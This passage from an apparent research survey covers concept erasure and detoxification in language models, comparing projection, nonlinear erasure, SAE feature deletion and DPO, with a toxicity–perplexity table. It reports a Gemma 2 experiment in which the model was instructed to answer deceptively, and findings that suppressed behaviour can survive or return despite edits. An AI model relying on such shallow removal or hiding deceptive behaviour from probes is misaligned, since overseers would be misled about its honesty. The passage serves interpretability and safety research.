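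The same experiments compare DPO with subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer. DPO gave lower toxicity and lower perplexity in all four models. This is evidence that fine-tuning removes a concept better than subtracting a single direction does, although a probe's weights may be a poor choice of direction.

Toxicity also seems to be spread over many layers. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports poor results from adapting a knowledge-unlearning method to toxicity, and switches to an objective that covers several layers. If a model only bypasses a concept, the suppressed behaviour can return after further training.

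### What remains after projection

Projection deletes a direction exactly, but other directions may also encode the concept. Gonen and Goldberg tested this in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) using word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for single words. An earlier method had removed the gender direction from words that aren't inherently gendered, such as "nurse". Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and sorted them into two clusters with an algorithm that used no gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the removal and 50% by chance.

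"Nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver" after projection, which had moved all three words in much the same way. A nonlinear classifier trained on some of the biased words predicted the bias of others with 88.9% accuracy after projection, compared with 98.3% before it. These were the most stereotyped words in the vocabulary, so both figures would probably be lower for ordinary words.

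Even a linear classifier can recover a concept after a single projection. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which an activation stores the same value twice, as $(y, y)$. Projecting out the first entry leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new linear probe can read the second entry. In small networks trained on artificial tasks, such as counting open brackets, new probes recovered almost all of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

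Projecting out more directions can remove every linear trace of a concept, and LEACE is guaranteed to do this in one step, but nonlinear traces can survive. A small neural network may detect them because its output can depend on how entries combine or how far a value is from 0, while a linear classifier can only compute a weighted sum of the entries.

Nonlinear classifiers can often still detect a concept after it has been removed, even by methods designed to stop them. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tried to hide gender in biographies and race, inferred from dialect, in tweets. With the best earlier methods, a nonlinear classifier still beat chance by 8 to 14 percentage points. Their method, Obliviator, brought the classifier close to chance by reshaping the activations in many small steps.

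*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reduces the loss of other information from such removal. Its method trains an autoencoder whose code must be independent of the concept but must, together with the concept, be enough to rebuild the original activation. On BERT, when erasure had brought the accuracy of gender prediction down to 56%, near chance, a classifier could still identify a person's profession 74% of the time, compared with 56% to 61% after Obliviator. Predicting a profession is much easier than writing fluent text, so these results are weak evidence about fluency.

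### What deleting dictionary entries leaves behind

PaCE and some SAE edits delete the unwanted dictionary entries, then add back the residual, which is the part of the activation the dictionary doesn't capture. Any trace of the concept in the residual therefore remains after the edit.

The residual can be large. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured a normalised squared error of 0.21 for an SAE for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the activation can predict a large part of the residual, so it isn't just noise. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that suppressed behaviour can return through the residual even while the edited features stay close to their new values.

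Feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) spreads one concept across several features, leaves further traces of the concept after removal. The clearest recent examples come from image generators. In *SAEmnesia* (2025), an ordinary SAE's best feature for an object covered only part of the object in the image and was active inconsistently during generation. *SAEmnesia* added supervision during training to gather each concept into one feature.

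*ESSI* (2026) checks for such traces with a probe on the raw activations, which can detect a concept through features that the edit missed. If the probe finds nothing, that result applies only to the edited layer, because later layers and the text prompt can still restore the concept. The final test therefore has to be done on the generated image or, for a language model, the generated text.

The opposite problem is a feature that is active for several concepts. If one feature is active for both insults and harsh film reviews, deleting it would weaken the insults but could also make the reviews vague or oddly polite. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) finds considerable overlap of this kind in some features and proposes a gentler edit. If only insults push the feature above a certain value, the edit strongly suppresses values above that point and reduces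 the values shared with reviews less.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a test called targeted probe perturbation, which measures both problems. Researchers delete the features for one concept and check whether the probe for that concept gets worse while probes for other concepts still work. *ReSAE* (2026) introduces a type of SAE that did well on this test but usually did worse than ordinary SAEs at removing a misleading cue while keeping the information a task needs, probably because deleting several features together also removed useful information. A longer list of deletions, which helped PaCE remove toxicity, can therefore do more unintended damage. Both tests score classifiers, so they don't show how fluent the model's harmless text would be after the deletions.

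### What probes and ablations can prove

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but the model may not use that information. Tiwari and colleagues tested this with a probe for truth in Gemma 2, which was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

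Deleting features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. The gap was smaller on statements that the researchers hadn't used to choose the features, at 12.2% against 8.5%. With 16 features deleted, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The deletions didn't make the model more honest, but a developer who looked only at the number of changed answers could think they controlled its truthfulness.

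A probe that fails to find a concept is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because a different kind of classifier, or more training data, might still find the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore tests erasure with both linear and nonlinear classifiers.

Ablations have similar limits. Deleting a direction can change the output without removing the concept. In Jiang's bracket task, deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, yet a new probe could read the bracket count as well as before. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that if deleting a feature changes nothing, the model may still normally use it and have a second way to produce the same result.

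Jiang recommends training a new probe after every deletion. To test whether a model needs a concept, he deletes directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the damage with that caused by deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, deleting the concept's directions removed 71% and 89% of task accuracy, while deleting random directions removed less than 3%. The task required the deleted information, so these losses don't predict how much damage removing toxicity would do.

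### Whether hiding a concept costs less fluency

A small change to the model may preserve fluency because it removes so little. DPO's penalty for drifting from the original model favours small changes, and Yang, Sondej and colleagues suggest that safety may have to be shallow for the model to stay fluent. If so, a method that scores best on the trade-off between toxicity and fluency may have an advantage because it leaves most of the components that produce toxic text unchanged.

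DPO raised GPT-2's perplexity by only about 7% but more than doubled Llama's, even though its changes were spread thinly in both models. Thinly spread changes can evidently still reduce fluency, at least as measured by perplexity.

Within a single method, removing a concept more thoroughly tends to remove more of the other information too. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a concept became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions of the activation, and each discarded dimension may also carry other information. But the loss also depends on the model. Akbari and colleagues found that hiding gender harmed profession predictions less with activations from newer models than with BERT's, probably because the newer models represent gender and profession more separately.

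Simai and colleagues also used their autoencoder to detoxify text from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 by converting toxic activations into non-toxic ones. They compared this method with Activation Addition at several strengths. The last column shows how similar the continuation is to the prompt.

| Edit | Toxicity | Perplexity | Similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
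| Activation Addition, weak | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 |
| Autoencoder, weak | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| Activation Addition, medium | 0.047 | 4.98 | 0.301 |
| Autoencoder, medium | 0.037 | 4.77 | 0.303 |
| Activation Addition, strong | 0.029 | 6.60 | 0.264 |
| Autoencoder, strong | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

The autoencoder was somewhat better at the two lower strengths, but both methods made the text less predictable and less relevant as toxicity fell, so a more complete theory of erasure didn't remove the trade-off.

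Whether hiding a concept is enough depends on how people will use the model. A chatbot that has to recognise abuse in a user's message, or help moderate a forum, needs some internal representation of abuse, so erasing that representation completely could make it worse at these tasks. A developer who publishes a model's weights has more reason to want the concept gone, since other people can then train the model further.
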